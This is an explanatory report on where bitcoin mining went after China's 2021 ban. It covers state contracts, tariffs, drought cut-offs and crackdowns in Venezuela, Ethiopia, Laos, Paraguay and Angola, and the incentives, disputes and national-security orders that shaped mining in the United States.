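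Nobody has published a count since billing began, so it is uncertain how much mining survived. Miners who pay for their power now have little to gain, because by early December 2026 even an Antminer S21 XP could cover its electricity only if power cost about 5.9 cents per kilowatt-hour or less. Miners who bypass the meter can still profit, but they are now stealing from a Serbian-owned supplier that has its own reasons to stop them.

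### Venezuela's licences and the fall of the regulator

Venezuela subsidised electricity so heavily that it was almost free, and high inflation made bitcoin attractive to people with savings. But mining was risky. In the 2010s police arrested miners on charges such as electricity theft, and miners complained that officers demanded money or took their machines. In 2020 the crypto regulator, Sunacrip, introduced a licensing system that should have reduced that risk. The army opened its own mining centre the same year, so it clearly had an interest in the business, but it is harder to establish how many private farms paid officers for protection.

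Sunacrip was headed by Joselit Ramírez. Monitoreamos, a Venezuelan news site, describes him as Tareck El Aissami's man. El Aissami was then oil minister and one of the most powerful figures in the government. Police detained Ramírez on 17 March 2023, according to CriptoNoticias (2023), and President Nicolás Maduro replaced him with a board to restructure the agency. Prosecutors investigating corruption in oil sales alleged that officials had run some of the sales through Sunacrip, and announced the arrest of 10 officials and 11 businessmen. Two of those arrested came from the agency's mining section, according to CryptoNewz's *Venezuela’s Anti-Corruption Investigation Rocks Cryptocurrency Industry*.

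On 24 March, a week after the arrest, Sunacrip ordered every mining farm and crypto exchange in the country to stop operating, CriptoNoticias reported. A worker who had been at a farm in central Venezuela for more than two years feared for his job. More than 15 farms in Carabobo and Lara states stayed switched off, according to CriptoNoticias.

The licensed farms lost their electricity and had to stop mining because Sunacrip, the agency that had licensed them, was under investigation, whether or not they had done anything wrong. Their licences were lawful, but in practice they were good for only a week after the agency's head lost his political protection.

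Venezuela went further on 17 May 2024, when its electricity ministry announced that it would disconnect all miners from the national grid. Days earlier, the authorities had seized more than 2,300 Antminer S19J Pro machines in Maracay, according to TheEnergyMag's *Venezuela Cracks Down On Bitcoin Miners Amid Grid Concerns* (2024). The machines, a 2021 model, would together have drawn about 7 MW. So many identical machines suggest a commercial investor rather than hobbyists, although it is unclear from the reports whether the owner was Venezuelan. Miners who generated their own electricity did not appear to be a target.

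Maduro lost power in January 2026, when American forces captured him, but his party stayed in government. That August it sent members to 335,000 homes to promote saving electricity and reaffirmed his mining ban, as Hernandez (2026) reports in *PSUV despliega campaña de ahorro eléctrico y ratifica prohibición de minería cripto*. The licences had depended on one official, but the ban outlasted Maduro's presidency because the country was still short of electricity.

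## Ethiopia, Laos, Paraguay and Angola: miners and surplus hydropower

The state power companies of Ethiopia, Laos and Paraguay sold electricity to miners under contract because their dams could produce more than domestic customers could use. In Abkhazia and northern Kosovo, by contrast, miners used electricity that nobody was properly billing for. All three companies later raised their prices or cut supply. Angola also had surplus hydropower, but its miners are not known to have had contracts, and mining has been a crime there since 2024.

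### The surplus-power bargain

Dams are expensive to build but cost very little to run, and the loans that paid for them fall due whether or not the power is sold. When a reservoir is full, any water that does not pass through the turbines goes over the spillway and produces no income. The lines that would carry the power to towns and factories are often built years after the dam. The Deep Dive's *Hydropower To Bitcoin* describes the electricity that Ethiopia sold to miners as power previously "wasted due to a lack of transmission infrastructure".

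A miner can set up at the nearest substation within months, use power day and night, and pay in dollars, because bitcoins sell for dollars. At 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price in Ethiopia until late 2025, a mining farm that draws 100 MW all year pays $28 million. If the water would otherwise have gone to waste, nearly all of that is a gain for the power company.

The gain from selling surplus power to miners shrinks once others can use the electricity. New power lines connect households and factories, and cross-border lines reach foreign buyers who may pay more. Drought removes the surplus. It can also make even wet-season sales costly, because water used to generate power for miners in August is no longer available in March. If the power company then runs short, it may have to import electricity at a higher price than its miners pay.

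### Ethiopia's contracts and income

Ethiopia legalised industrial mining in 2022. Foreign miners must deal with three state bodies, according to the US International Trade Administration. The Ethiopian Investment Commission grants the licence, the Information Network Security Administration oversees the technology, and Ethiopian Electric Power (EEP) supplies the electricity.

Most of the companies that came were Chinese. At the start of 2025, EEP had registered about 20 miners and around a dozen were operating, according to NTU (2025), a university in Singapore. BIT Mining, which had dropped its plans for a large farm in Kazakhstan in 2021, sent older machines to Ethiopia, where cheap power could keep them profitable for longer. By September 2026, EEP had contracts with 39 mining companies, 31 of them operating, according to Capital Newspaper's *El Niño drought threatens Ethiopian power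 supply to crypto miners* (2026). InternetUA's *31 криптоферма залишилася без колишніх обсягів енергії* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that more than 30 Chinese companies had come for the low tariff.

EEP's income from miners grew rapidly. The table uses the Ethiopian fiscal year, which ends in early July. The average loads for the first and last years are calculated from income at 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour.

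| Fiscal year | EEP's income from miners | Average load |
|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | $25 million or $55 million | 90–200 MW |
| 2024/25 | $220 million | 775 MW |
| 2025/26 | $335.5 million | Up to 1,200 MW |

Kana Television's *Ethiopian Electric Power Earned $475.5 Million in Foreign Currency This Fiscal Year* gives the lower figure for 2023/24 and reports that most miners were still paying in birr, the local currency. NTU gives the higher figure, $55 million, but The Deep Dive applies that amount to ten months of 2024, so the two figures may cover different periods.

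The next year's figures are firmer. Addis Fortune (2025) put the miners' electricity use at 27% of national production, or 43.1% of the 15,760 gigawatt-hours that the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam, the country's largest, should produce in an average year. That is about 6,800 gigawatt-hours, which would cost $217 million at 3.2 cents a kilowatt-hour, almost exactly what EEP reported.

Capital Newspaper makes a much less plausible claim, that the farms at full capacity use nearly a third of Ethiopia's 9,752 MW of installed capacity. A third would be about 3,250 MW, and using that much all year would take more electricity than the whole country produced in 2024/25. The newspaper probably confused capacity with output. Dams rarely have enough water to run every turbine at once, and a third of actual output is close to the 1,200 MW in the table.

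Estimates of Ethiopia's share of world mining also look high. An industry representative quoted by Capital Newspaper (2025) thought it might be 7% to 10%. With good 2021 machines, 1,200 MW would produce about 40 exahashes per second, or 4% of the network at the time of the estimate. A 7% share would require machines nearly twice as efficient, but companies such as BIT Mining were sending their old machines to Ethiopia.

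### A phase-out that raised prices

On 7 August 2025 EEP's chief executive, Ashebir Balcha, said the company would sign no more mining contracts and intended to end the existing ones. He called mining a temporary way to earn foreign currency that had never been part of EEP's long-term plans, according to The Energy Mag's *Ethiopia Intends to Wind Down Bitcoin Mining Citing Grid Strain* (2025). EEP projected that miners could soon use a third of the country's electricity.

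Within weeks, EEP told Capital Newspaper that it planned to earn $312.5 million from miners in the new fiscal year, 42% more than in the last. It beat that target, and miners supplied 71% of its foreign currency, while exports to Kenya, Djibouti and Sudan brought in $140 million. Kana Television reports that another 25 mining companies were seeking supply agreements in December 2025, including the Russian company BitCluster, which had a $250 million facility on the outskirts of Addis Ababa. It is unclear how many of the 39 contracts in force the following September were signed after the supposed halt.

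From 1 December 2025, EEP charged miners according to the time of day and how much power it guaranteed them, instead of a flat rate. The industry representative told Addis Fortune that the price would rise from 3.2 cents (3.6 cents with tax) to more than 6 cents by the third year. He warned that miners could leave for other African countries and that EEP's revenue would then disappear "overnight".

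In early December 2026, even the efficient Antminer S21 XP needed electricity at about 5.9 cents per kilowatt-hour or less to break even. Unless mining income recovers, the planned tariff could therefore drive miners out without a ban.

### The drought of 2026

Ethiopia gets almost all its electricity from hydropower. The reservoirs normally fill fastest in July and August, but in the summer of 2026 inflows fell by about 20%, and forecasters expected a severe El Niño, the Pacific warming that can bring drought to Ethiopia. EEP had agreed to deliver 98% of the miners' contracted power, but to save water it reduced that to 75%, then 50% and finally 23%.

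At a briefing on 28 August, Ashebir acknowledged the 98% promised in the contracts but said that mining and exports were "secondary priorities" after the public and domestic industry (Yaregal, 2026, *Ethiopia Cuts Power Supply to Data Mining Firms by 75%, CEO Reveals*). Miners had complained, but he would not restore their supply "while leaving our people in the dark". In September EEP's spokesman, Moges Mekonnen, warned of measures "up to outright termination". If the miners had been drawing 1,200 MW, the cut freed about 900 MW.

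EEP gave up a lot of revenue to do this. In the previous year miners had paid it 50.37 billion birr, about 35% of its revenue and more than any other group of customers. Capital Newspaper's *EEP’s power export revenue reaches $76.62 million in the first quarter* (2026) puts technology companies at 26.7% of domestic revenue for the following quarter, July to early October. The customer shares it lists add up to almost exactly domestic revenue's share of the total, so 26.7% is probably a share of total revenue. In that case technology companies, most of them miners, paid about 8.3 billion birr, a third less than the miners' quarterly average the year before. If 26.7% is a share of domestic revenue, they paid 6.5 billion, about half that average.

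Even so, EEP's total revenue, helped by foreign buyers, was 14% above target, although EEP had lowered its projections because of the drought. The reported $76.62 million in export income is hard to reconcile with EEP's accounts in birr, which imply about $43 million at the previous year's exchange rate. The larger figure may include payments from miners. But even $43 million is about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour exported, nearly twice the miners' old price. Ashebir had ranked exports alongside mining, but EEP told Capital Newspaper that it intended to honour its export contracts and made no such promise to miners.

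Nearly half of Ethiopians still have no electricity, so selling so much power to foreign miners is controversial. Ending those sales would not have brought electricity to many homes while the lines to reach them were missing. The objection becomes stronger as the grid expands, and stronger still during a drought, when miners and households depend on the same stored water.

EEP planned to review the cut in October, but it is unclear what it decided. By late November, many miners had less reason to want the power back, because a good 2021 machine was earning 3.6 cents for each kilowatt-hour it used, exactly the old Ethiopian price including tax.

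### BitFuFu's unfinished purchase

BitFuFu, the Bitmain-backed company that abandoned its machines in Kazakhstan in 2021, wanted to stop depending on other companies' farms. In October 2024 it announced that it would buy a majority stake in an Ethiopian company with an 80 MW site. It paid the sellers $4.1 million and installed about 13,700 machines, but two years later it had still not completed the purchase, according to Capital Newspaper's *BitFuFu evaluates terminating $4.1M Ethiopian bitcoin mining deal amid power dispute* (2026).

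On 28 September 2026 the site's power supplier gave the Ethiopian company ten days to pay its overdue bills and threatened to seize the assets pledged as security. The bills were still unpaid when BitFuFu disclosed the dispute. BitFuFu had not signed the power contract, so it had no direct claim on the supplier. It was considering cancelling the purchase, demanding its money and machines back, and taking the sellers to arbitration.

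BitFuFu's chief executive, Leo Lu, said the dispute would have little extra effect on production because the company had already allowed for power cuts. By then, BitFuFu valued all the machines at only $1.74 million, or about $127 each. Machines with the same hash rate would have cost about $97 million at July 2021 prices.

### Laos: six companies, then fifteen

Laos calls itself the battery of South-East Asia, but by 2021 its state power company, Electricité du Laos (EDL), had more electricity than it could sell at home. A subsidiary of the Chinese company PowerChina now says EDL owes it $555 million over a hydropower project. Chanthaboun Soukaloun, the deputy energy minister, blames the debt on a gap between projected and actual demand. He also says his ministry proposed supplying miners because of the surplus, according to The Star's *Laos plans to pull plug on crypto miners by early 2026*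 (2025).

On 9 September 2021 the Lao prime minister's office authorised six companies to mine and trade cryptocurrency in a pilot programme. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Laos Initiates Pilot Project for Cryptocurrency Mining and Trading* (2021), a law firm's summary, says they would buy electricity under an agreement that capped its price. The programme came about two weeks before China outlawed all cryptocurrency transactions, but well after the summer closures had sent Chinese miners looking for sites. Pulitzer Center's *The Lights Dim on Laos’ Brief Bitcoin Dream* (2025) instead dates it to a few days after China's ban.

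Laos's entry terms favoured companies with capital and local partners. Blockworks' *Laos’ pro-crypto miner policy backfires during severe drought* lists the requirements as Lao ownership, a $5 million deposit and a minimum purchase of 10 MW under a renewable six-year supply contract. A licence cost about $500,000, according to the Pulitzer Center, and miners also paid $1 million for every 10 MW they used. If that charge was yearly, it added about 1.1 cents to each kilowatt-hour. In return, miners got duty-free machines, free transmission and cheaper power in the rainy season.

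The government eventually licensed 15 companies and expected about $180 million from mining in 2022. Licences and capacity charges would have brought in less than $60 million, even with all 15 companies licensed and 500 MW in use, which was the industry's peak. The government must have expected the rest to come from electricity sales or other taxes.

Only six of the companies were publicly named. Win Ko Ko Aung, a researcher at the Bitcoin Policy Institute, told the Pulitzer Center that people with government connections benefited most, because only they could get permits. There is little public evidence of who those people were. American authorities have accused one licensed company, Warp Data, of belonging to the network of Chen Zhi, the Prince Group founder whose alleged bitcoin hoard came from the Lubian pool. If true, the accusation would explain where some of the money for Lao mining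 came from, but not how Warp Data got its licence.

### Unpaid fees and the first cut-off

Bitcoin lost more than 60% of its value in 2022, and some of the licensed companies stopped paying. In August 2023, EDL announced it would stop supplying miners, citing drought and high demand. An employee also told the Laotian Times (*Laos Suspends Power Supply to Cryptocurrency Mining Businesses*) that miners could not pay their electricity bills. EDL wanted to save power for customers at home and for exports to Thailand in the coming dry season.

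Prime Minister Sonexay Siphandone was more forgiving. He told parliament that November that companies owed the state $20 million in fees, separate from what they owed EDL. The government had set the fees when bitcoin was worth more than twice as much, so it cut the debt in half, according to KPL's *Laos to suspend business operations in cryptocurrency mining and trade* (2023). He also threatened to suspend, fine or close companies that still broke their agreements.

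EDL's cut-off either did not last or never covered the whole industry. An EDL adviser quoted in South China Morning Post's *Crypto mining, erratic rain spark power outages* (2024) said that mining made up more than a third of Lao electricity demand by May 2024. This is hard to reconcile with Soukaloun's later statement that mining peaked in 2021 and 2022.

Laos's electricity surplus had meanwhile disappeared. Demand rose by 45% in three years, more than twice the 21% that planners had forecast, and the energy ministry blamed mining for most of the difference, according to Laotian Times' *Laos*. Drought cut hydropower output by 10% in 2023, and the ministry expected a similar fall in 2024. The ministry's figures show that Laos imported 828 million kilowatt-hours more than it exported in the first four months of 2024, an average of about 285 MW, which was much less than miners had used at their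 peak.

Most Lao dams could not fill the gap because they sell their output to Thailand and Vietnam under long-term contracts. Laos exported nearly 69% of its electricity in 2023 and still had to buy some back, at about double the export price. EDL could therefore lose money on every kilowatt-hour it sold to a miner in the dry season.

Keith Barney of the Australian National University told the Pulitzer Center that the damage depended on where the farms were. Parts of northern Laos still had power that the unfinished grid could not carry to the capital, Vientiane. A farm there used surplus power, while one near Vientiane or Pakse was likely to increase electricity imports from Thailand. Kazakhstan had the same problem, with power stations in the north and farms in the south.

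### The plan to end supply in early 2026

In August 2025 the Lao technology ministry reaffirmed plans to expand mining as a use for surplus hydropower. Two months later Soukaloun told Reuters that the government might stop supplying miners by the end of March 2026. He said mining created fewer jobs and less value than other industries, and that the government would rather supply metal refineries, electric vehicle makers and AI data centres. EDL had already reduced the miners' load from 500 MW to about 150 MW.

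The government had meant to stop supplying miners in 2025, but it continued because heavy rain had filled the reservoirs, leaving enough water to generate power for both miners and exports.

It is unclear whether the government carried out the plan. In August 2026, Mugglehead's *Malaysia crypto raid exposes Southeast Asia’s growing electricity theft problem* (2026) still said that Laos intended to end the supply. If EDL did cut off the last miners, this did not end the country's shortages. That September, The Straits Times' *Lights out in Laos as electricity exports surge* (2026) reported frequent outages, including at one of the main public hospitals in Vientiane, and blamed exports and an ageing grid. An extra 150 MW would help only where the lines could deliver it.

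### Paraguay: higher prices for miners who stayed

Paraguay owns half of Itaipú, a 14,000 MW dam on its border with Brazil. It uses only part of its share and sells the rest to Brazil under a 1973 treaty. Miners in Paraguay therefore compete for the surplus with Brazil, which takes whatever they don't. The miners buy power from the state utility, ANDE, at tariffs set in dollars.

In 2022 Paraguay's congress passed a bill that would have recognised mining as an industrial activity. President Mario Abdo Benítez vetoed all of it, partly on ANDE's advice, according to CriptoTendencias. To avoid subsidising miners and data centres, ANDE then put them in a special group of heavy users and raised their prices by between 6% and 58%, depending on voltage and how much power they used at peak times. CriptoNoticias reports increases of 26% for customers on 220-kilovolt lines and 36% for those on 66-kilovolt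 lines, with the largest increase for some companies that had their own lines.

The next increase, of up to 16%, came in June 2024. It applied to miners who operated legally and was the first in almost two years, according to CriptoNoticias. ANDE's president said no miner had left the country. The head of the mining chamber, Juanjo Benítez Rickmann, replied that this was true only while companies still hoped to negotiate, and that they had been asking ANDE to cancel contracts since the beginning of August, according to CriptoFácil.

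Later estimates support ANDE's account. Hashrate Index put Paraguay at 3.9% of the world's hash rate in the last quarter of 2025, or about 40 exahashes. Even the most efficient machines would need more than 500 MW to produce that. Some companies left, but they could sell their sites. In 2025 Bitfarms, a Canadian company, sold a 200 MW site at Yguazú, near Itaipú, to its Canadian rival HIVE, and it later agreed to sell its remaining farm in Paraguay.

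Paraguayans disagree about whether miners pay too much or too little. Salyn Buzarquis, a member of congress, called the 2024 increase "robbery" of legal miners and said they already paid more than buyers in Brazil and Argentina. Critics writing for Biodiversidad LA argue that Paraguay used to sell power to its neighbours for very little and now practically gives it away to miners. They put the price for Argentina, which buys power from another shared dam, at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Both complaints may be partly right, because miners could be paying more than the neighbours but less than the power is worth to Paraguay.

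Paraguay treated unlicensed miners more harshly. In April 2024, senators proposed a 180-day moratorium on mining after a series of power cuts they blamed on illegal farms. The bill did not pass, but in July the country raised the maximum prison sentence for stealing electricity to ten years. ANDE and prosecutors raided dozens of farms that year, many in the east near Itaipú, and seized thousands of machines.

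Licensed miners may face a bigger threat from customers the government prefers. In February 2026 the government issued decrees offering cheaper electricity to AI data centres and green hydrogen producers, according to MercoPress' *Paraguay courts AI data centers and green hydrogen with discounted power rates* (2026). Energy experts objected, and the plan contributed to a labour dispute at ANDE. The decrees rest on the same argument that once favoured miners, that Paraguay should earn more from its surplus electricity.

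### Angola: no contract and a criminal ban

Angola built large dams on the Kwanza river in the 2010s, including the 2,070 MW Laúca plant, before it had finished the lines to carry their output to the centre and south. Like Ethiopia, it had cheap surplus power, in this case in the north, but its government did not make miners a comparable public offer. Chinese operators set up mining farms anyway, and there is little documentation of how they got their electricity.

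In April 2024 Angola made cryptocurrency mining a crime punishable by up to 12 years in prison. China's embassy warned its citizens about the new law, which suggests it knew many of them were involved.

The first large operation against the farms to be reported internationally took place in the summer of 2025, as part of a campaign against cybercrime coordinated by INTERPOL. INTERPOL announced that Angola had closed 25 mining centres run by 60 Chinese nationals. The authorities confiscated 45 illicit power stations, along with mining and computer equipment worth more than $37 million, and planned to use what they had seized to improve electricity supply in poor areas. The equipment averaged nearly $1.5 million per site, so these were commercial farms.

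"Power stations" here may include substations and transformers. A farm that taps the grid on that scale is hard to hide from local network staff, and in Kazakhstan such staff took bribes or followed their employers' orders. Something similar may have happened in Angola, but no official has been publicly linked to the farms.

More than two years after Angola's ban, some miners still thought the power was worth the risk of prison. Angola closed more mining sites during the next INTERPOL campaign, from 29 June to 31 August 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Angolan Authorities Shut Illicit Crypto-Mining Sites in INTERPOL Sweep* (2026).

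### What a written contract was worth

None of the contracts gave miners both the power and the price they had expected for the whole term. EEP delivered less than a quarter of the power it had promised. EDL announced a cut-off within two years of the first six-year agreements, and its plan for March 2026 would have ended supply before any of them expired. ANDE kept supplying its miners but raised their prices twice.

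There is also no public record of a utility paying miners for power it failed to deliver. Laos came closest when it halved the unpaid fees, but it did so because bitcoin's price had fallen, and the relief went to companies behind on their payments. In Ethiopia, a miner with a 98% guarantee would appear to have a strong contractual claim, but to pursue it the miner would have to sue the only company that can sell it electricity, while that company is considering ending the contract.

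Contracts did give miners time. EEP reduced supply in steps, and Soukaloun announced the Lao deadline more than five months ahead. A company with that much notice can find another site and ship its machines, whereas the Angolan operators lost their machines and risked prison. In Paraguay, a departing company could also sell its lawful site. But a supply contract protects only the company that signed it, and BitFuFu's machines were at risk because of another company's debts.

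How long the miners stayed depended more on water than on their contracts. Heavy rain kept Lao mining farms running past the government's first deadline, while Ethiopian farms lost most of their power within a few months because of poor rain. Informal protection can last for years, as it apparently did for some farms in Angola, but operators have no warning of when it will end.

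## The United States: the largest destination

The United States took in more of the mining that left China than any other country. Its share of the world's hash rate rose from 21.8% in June 2021 to 35.4% in August, according to fDi Intelligence. Machines hidden in China probably inflated the August share, but the growth lasted. Philpot's latest estimate, for the third quarter of 2026, is 36.7%, or about 345 exahashes per second. That is nearly five times the American hash rate on the last Cambridge map, for January 2022.

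The estimate may overstate the United States' share. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) combines pool data, machine sales and the use of mining software, and Luxor, which owns Hashrate Index, does much of its business with North American miners. A survey by Cambridge Judge Business School gives a much higher figure, 75.4%, but the school warns that American firms were especially keen to respond.

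### What miners got for a higher power price

Companies in the Cambridge survey, which mined mostly in the United States, paid a median of 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity. Ethiopia charged 3.2 cents until late 2025. For a 30 MW farm running all year, the difference comes to about $3.4 million.

An owner could treat that sum as an annual insurance premium. At mid-July 2021 prices, the farm's machines were worth about $62 million, so the premium was 5.5% of their value. It was worth paying if the owner thought the chance of losing the machines in the cheaper country was more than one in 18 each year. It would not be worth paying for old machines. BitFuFu valued its machines in Ethiopia at about $127 each in 2026, so 10,000 of them would be worth $1.3 million, much less than one year's premium. BIT Mining's choices fit this pattern, since it preferred Ohio to Kazakhstan in 2021 and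 later sent its older machines to Ethiopia.

American hosts also withhold machines, but the owner can take them to court. Shortly before the 2024 halving, a hosting company in the north-west locked out its client Block Mining and kept the bitcoins the client's machines earned. In December 2025 a federal judge found the host liable, according to Block Mining's law firm, McDermott Will & Schulte. The ruling came about 20 months after the halving, a long wait for an owner whose machines lose value quickly.

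Foreign owners can sue too, as Bitmain (2024), the Chinese manufacturer, did when it asked a federal court in Missouri to make a host called JWKJ return about $15 million worth of machines. It accused JWKJ of stealing about 0.37 bitcoins a day by directing the machines to a mining pool of its own choice. By contrast, the miners who lost machines to customs officers on the way out of Kazakhstan had little hope of getting them back.

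Alexander Neumueller, the lead author of the Cambridge survey, told Fox Business in *US solidifying itself as bitcoin mining hub* that the country had the right mix of capital markets and "attractive energy access". Access to capital allowed Riot Platforms, a large Nasdaq-listed miner, to pay about $571 million for machines in 2024 and 2025 without borrowing to buy them (Riot Platforms, 2026). It made a net loss of $663 million in 2025 but ended the year with more than $1.9 billion in cash and bitcoin.

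Bit Digital, also listed on Nasdaq, gave "jurisdictional diversification" as a reason for leaving China. One of its new sites, near Buffalo, New York, used power from the Niagara River.

### How Texas pays miners to switch off

State politicians courted the industry. In June 2021 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, tweeted that "Texas will be the crypto leader". Wyoming's legislature has a committee on blockchain, and the state stood to collect a royalty on every machine at one farm planned for public land. Lee Bratcher, president of the Texas Blockchain Council, a lobby group for miners, said in early 2024 that Texas had more than 20 industrial farms, which could together draw up to 2,300 MW.

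The most valuable support comes from the rules of the Texas electricity market, which apply to other large power users as well. The Texas Tribune's *Texan Bitcoin miners profit by using less electricity* (2024) describes two ways to earn money from curtailment:

- A miner buys electricity in advance at a fixed price. When the market price soars, it switches off its machines and sells the electricity back.
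- ERCOT, the operator of the main Texas grid, pays large users a standby fee for the right to reduce their load when supply is short. The user gets the fee whether or not ERCOT needs the reduction.

Riot did both in August 2023, during a heat wave. The table uses figures from Riot Platforms' *Riot Announces August 2023 Production and Operations Updates* (2023) and *Riot Responds to Recent Inquiries Regarding Its Power Strategy* (2023), a statement the company issued two days later.

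| Riot in August 2023 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Bitcoins mined | 333, worth about $9.5 million at Riot's average selling price |
| Credits for electricity sold back to its supplier, TXU | $24.2 million |
| Fees from ERCOT | $7.4 million |
| Electricity Riot did not use | 84,000 MWh, an average of 113 MW |

Riot therefore earned more than three times as much from curtailment as from mining. It had to pay for its fixed-price electricity either way, so by switching off it lost only the bitcoin it could have mined. Its results for July 2022 give a rough value for that bitcoin. Riot gave up 11,717 MWh that month, about 14% of its usual running time, and received $9.5 million, according to Fortune (2022). It made $6.9 million from bitcoin in the rest of the month, or about $96 per MWh. At that rate, the 84,000 MWh it gave up in August 2023 would have produced about $8 million worth of bitcoin, so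 switching off left Riot about $24 million better off.

Riot's credits in August 2023 were exceptionally high. They totaled $71 million in all of 2023, $34 million in 2024 and $57 million in 2025, when they covered a fifth of the power bill for its own mining. Credits can still make Texas as cheap as the jurisdictions that attracted miners with low tariffs. According to *Riot Announces July 2025 Production and Operations Updates* (2025), Riot's power cost 2.8 cents per kilowatt-hour after credits that month. This was less than Ethiopia's flat rate.

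Critics object that miners create the demand and then collect money for reducing it. Mandy DeRoche of the environmental law group Earthjustice called the rewards "lucrative and unfair". Households in similar schemes typically get credits of $25 to $85. Riot objected to a news headline saying that Texas had paid it $31.7 million, pointing out that most of the money came from TXU, a private company, and that Riot's fees were less than 1% of what ERCOT's programme paid out at the time. A farm that can shut down in minutes is useful to a grid in trouble, but without the farm the grid would have had 113 MW less demand to meet.

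Kazakh and Ethiopian miners also had to switch off when power ran short, and there is no record that anyone paid them for it. Texan miners are in a more secure position because steel mills and oil companies earn money under the same rules. A politician who wanted to end the payments would have to oppose those industries as well, or single out miners.

### New York's moratorium and local opposition

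New York, by contrast, restricted mining, but only narrowly. In November 2022 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that barred the state for two years from issuing or renewing air permits for fossil-fuel power plants that housed bitcoin mining. Arnold & Porter's *Cryptic No More* (2025) notes that the law applied only to mines that took their power directly from such a plant. According to WSKG, Hochul said miners could still use hydro, wind or solar power, so the law posed little threat to Bit Digital's farm near Buffalo.

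The law also required the state's environment department to study the industry's effects by November 2023. A month before the moratorium expired on 22 November 2024, the department had not finished the study, according to Earthjustice's *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024). A draft followed in 2025.

New York used its climate law against Greenidge Generation, a well-known miner that runs its machines at its own fossil-fuel power plant. The state's Department of Environmental Conservation refused to renew the plant's air permit and later upheld the refusal, according to Earthjustice's *Another Decision Upholds Denial of Cryptominer Greenidge Generation's Air Permit*. Greenidge could appeal within the department and then go to court, whereas mining farms in Kazakhstan simply had their power cut in January 2022.

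Opposition also came from neighbours and power companies. In October 2023 campaigners protested for a week against a farm Riot was planning near Corsicana, Texas. The energy economist Ed Hirs feared that more farms would raise everyone's electricity prices. In Wyoming some miners found utilities unwilling to supply them.

### The MineOne order

The federal government has forced one Chinese-owned farm to close and sell its site. In September 2021, a small Wyoming company, Bison Blockchain, won the right to buy up to 75 MW from the local utility in Cheyenne. It needed money to build, so in June 2022 it agreed that another company, MineOne, would finance and own two farms while Bison built and ran them. Chinese nationals owned most of MineOne through a company in the British Virgin Islands. Bison says it knew only that its partners were "international investors".

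One of the sites, North Range, was within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which houses nuclear missiles, and close to a Microsoft data centre. Within weeks of the start of construction in October 2022, Bison received a report by Microsoft's national security team, already sent to the government, that raised concerns about the Chinese ownership and the location. According to Bison's account in TheEnergyMag's *Bison Seeks to Freeze MineOne's Proceeds from Wyoming Sales* (2024), MineOne afterwards agreed to host nearly 10,000 machines for Bitmain, then told Bison that Bitmain wanted Bison out of the project. Bison sued in May 2023.

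MineOne had not reported its purchase to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign deals for security risks. The committee investigated after a tip from the public and decided that no agreement with MineOne could reduce the risk enough. On 13 May 2024 President Joe Biden ordered the company to sell the property. It was the first time a president had blocked a property deal, according to Morrison Foerster's *President Biden Orders Cryptocurrency Miner to Divest Property Near Missile Base in Wyoming*.

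*Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Real Property of Cheyenne Leads* (Federal Register, 2024) gave MineOne 90 days to remove its equipment and everything it had built, and 120 days to sell the land to a buyer acceptable to CFIUS. Until then, MineOne's staff could enter the site only to carry out the order. Biden cited the site's closeness to the base and foreign-made equipment "potentially capable of facilitating surveillance and espionage activities", but did not allege that anyone there had spied.

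MineOne had signed a contract to sell both sites to CleanSpark, an American miner, five days before the order, perhaps because it expected one. CleanSpark's *Form 8-K* (2024) shows how the terms changed.

| | Contract of 8 May 2024 | Contracts of 29 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| North Range (45 MW), covered by the order | $11.25 million | $11.25 million |
| Campstool (30 MW), not covered | $7.5 million | $11.25 million |
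| Possible later payment | Up to $13.75 million | None |
| Maximum total | $32.5 million | $22.5 million |

The order therefore did not reduce the guaranteed price of North Range. The guaranteed total rose by $3.75 million, though MineOne gave up a possible later payment. The new contract also let MineOne keep the equipment, the buildings and its deposit with the power company, although the buildings were worth little because MineOne had to remove them. CleanSpark was mainly paying for the grid connections, which owners usually have to abandon when they flee a country.

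Wolfson (2024), in *Wyoming Bitcoin Company Gets $4.1 Million In Chinese Crypto Mine Settlement*, reports that Bison settled its lawsuit for $4.1 million, out of $15.5 million available from the sale. That left MineOne at most $18.4 million of the sale price, before legal fees, debts and the cost of clearing the site. Bitmain's machines would also have earned nothing until they were running at another site.

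Local politicians were keen to show that miners were still welcome. Jean (2024) reports in *Former Chinese Crypto Mine Near Cheyenne Air Force Base Has New American Owner* that a state legislator called the sale to CleanSpark the "best possible outcome".

### Chinese machines under investigation

Sean Murphy, formerly of Bison, complained that CleanSpark was buying Chinese machines for the same project, saying, "Everything that was sent packing is now all coming back." He put their cost at about $600 million, which is far too high for a 75 MW project. That much power would run about 25,000 machines of 3 kilowatts each, so each would have cost $24,000, whereas Bitmain was selling its S21 model for about $3,000 a few months later. Murphy's figure may cover CleanSpark's purchases for all its sites. But if he is right about where the machines came from, the change of owner addressed only part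 of the risk Biden had described.

The Department of Homeland Security later led an investigation, called Operation Red Sunset, into whether anyone could remotely control Bitmain's mining machines to spy or damage the power grid, according to The Block's *US probes Chinese bitcoin-mining machine giant Bitmain over national security concerns* (2025), which cites Bloomberg. Tom's Hardware's *Homeland Security thinks Chinese firm's Bitcoin mining chips could be used for espionage* reports that officials intercepted imports, took machines apart and tested the chips and code. Bitmain called the allegations "unequivocally false" and said it knew of no investigation.

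Bitmain makes most of the world's mining machines, so banning them would hurt American-owned farms far more than the MineOne order did. The company kept doing business in the country. In April 2025 it agreed to sell 6,933 machines already running at a site in Tennessee, and the buyer later sued it for failing to repair some of them, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitmain Sued Over $20.8M Tennessee "On-Rack" Bitcoin Hashrate Sale* (2025).

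### Strong hosts and weak ones

Philpot's figures for the third quarter of 2026 show that mobile computing does not always move to weak states. Kazakhstan, Iran, Ethiopia, Laos, Paraguay and Venezuela together had about 98 exahashes, less than a third of the American total. The estimate may miss hidden farms, especially in Iran. But even if Iranian miners had the 67 exahashes that the state power company's figures could support, the six countries would have less than half as much as the United States. Russia and China, which are not weak states, together had another 277 exahashes, though neither offers miners the legal protection they have in Texas.

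Miners who went elsewhere in 2021 often could not have moved to the United States, where hosts were short of space. Kazakhstan bordered China and had farms ready to take machines. Idle machines cost their owners so much that connecting them that week could be worth more than a better contract the following year.

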